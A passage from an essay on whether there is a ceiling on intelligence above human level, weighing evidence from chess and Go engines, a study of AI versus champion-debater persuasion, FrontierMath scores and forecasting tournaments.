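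Instead, faster computers and better methods of judging positions took machines far beyond that level. Gwern compares the chess engine Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2,882. The difference implies Komodo would score 94% against him, and Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. This calculation treats every game as a win or a loss, though many would be draws, and it compares ratings that people and engines earned against different sets of opponents. Even so, no one doubts that Komodo would win. The best engines' ratings have since passed 3,600.

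Draws now hide much of the difference between the strongest chess programs. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind reported in 2018, its AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 games and drew 839, a lead of only about 50 rating points. If perfect play leads to a draw, a program that draws nine games out of ten against a perfect player and loses the other is only 35 points below the maximum rating. The best programs may be close to perfect, and they play far better than any person ever has.

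Go usually has no draws, so larger gaps in skill are easier to see. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 in 2017, when the best professional was at roughly 3,600. The same neural network was rated only 3,055 when it didn't look ahead, so searching through possible moves added more than 2,000 points. These ratings come mostly from games between programs and may exaggerate the lead over people. Strong programs can also have strange weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program with a tactic that another program had discovered.

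### Persuasion by AI and by champion debaters

Unlike a board game, persuasion has no fixed rules, and an audience can ignore a good argument. The best test of AI persuasion is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a person for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI.

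Compared with the control group, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Random members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. The strongest human group, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points. These debaters had helped choose the topics and had eight paid hours to prepare. After coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they moved opinions by 9.7 points, but this improvement could be due to chance.

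The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. These models seem to have been no better than champion debaters at choosing what to say, but they could say much more in the same time.

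That suggests diminishing returns. About three times as many claims added roughly four points of persuasion. If the pattern continued, tripling the claims again would add another four points, but it would require more than 100 claims in a quarter of an hour, and most readers would give up before reading them all.

AI also did better than professional canvassers when money was at stake. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers raised it by 7 pence. AI's effect was three times as large, but the stakes were small because each participant had only £1 to give.

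Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A new donation test after about four and a half months found no detectable difference between AI and canvassers.

The experiment also favoured AI. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, and the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared material. A trusted friend might do better, and many people would refuse to have the conversation. Worryingly, false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. The results are good evidence that AI can beat skilled people at written persuasion, but not that a smarter AI could convince anyone of anything.

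### Research mathematics

Solving a math problem doesn't require an audience's cooperation or new measurements, so mathematics should be a good test of what thinking can do by itself. Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. The hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that may take specialists weeks to solve.

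When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The nearest human comparison used problems easier than those in Tier 4. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19%, and all the teams together solved about 35%. They would probably have solved many more with a few weeks, so this doesn't show how the best specialists would do on Tier 4. But no single mathematician is an expert in all the fields Tier 4 covers.

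The benchmark has other weaknesses. A model can sometimes get the right answer without a valid proof. Someone also already knew how to solve each problem, and choosing a fruitful question or inventing a new theory may be harder. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and had access to many of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, which makes older scores harder to compare with newer ones.

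Even with these reservations, an improvement from 5% to 98% in just over a year is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling slightly above human ability. Any such ceiling must at least be high enough for one system to solve specialist problems across many branches of mathematics. The test can't measure how much further AI could go, because even a model twice as capable could score only 2 percentage points higher.

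### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting world events depends on both thinking and information. In ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, people and AI models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. Its main measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

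In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, equivalent to always giving the correct outcome a probability of about 72%. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, equivalent to about 68%. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for how hard different questions were. If AI kept improving at the same rate, the institute expected it to match the superforecasters around the end of 2026.

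AI systems had also started to do well in open competitions. In the summer of 2025, a system built by the British start-up Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. This was a single tournament with about 60 questions, so luck could account for much of the result.

It is hard to say how much better than superforecasters anyone could be. Suppose the available evidence really supports a 70% chance that an event will happen. The best forecast is 70%, and its average score is

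0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A far more intelligent forecaster could improve on this only by noticing evidence that others missed or gathering more. Superforecasters are already near the ceiling if most of their 0.081 comes from uncertainty of this kind, but machines could eventually do much better if it comes mostly from the superforecasters' own mistakes.

### Which tasks would keep rewarding intelligence?

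The table gives examples of what holds back further progress in different tasks and how a more intelligent agent might respond.

| Task | Main limit | What more intelligence could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Thinking | Find the proof sooner, or find one that people would miss |
| Forecasting next month's weather | Information | Choose better measurements, up to the limits of chaos |
| Learning a drug's effects over 20 years | Time | Design a better study or find early warning signs |
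| Winning someone's agreement | Other people's choices | Make a better case or a better offer |
| Guessing a strong encryption key | Computation | Look for another way in |

Many tasks have more than one limit. Even with unlimited data about when two events occur together, a scientist may have to intervene to work out which one caused the other. Better thinking can identify the decisive experiment, but someone still has to run it, as in the research projects described earlier.

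Other people can also make themselves unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses each move at random with equal probability will break even on average against any opponent. Most people are bad at choosing randomly, so a clever opponent can beat them by spotting patterns, but loses that advantage if they roll a die to choose their moves.

Hartmann concludes from such limits that unpredictability would also cap an AI's power. But power doesn't always require accurate prediction. Gwern cites a remark attributed to von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A city that can't forecast floods a month ahead can build a sea wall. A general who can't foresee the enemy's next move may still win by responding within minutes when the enemy takes days.
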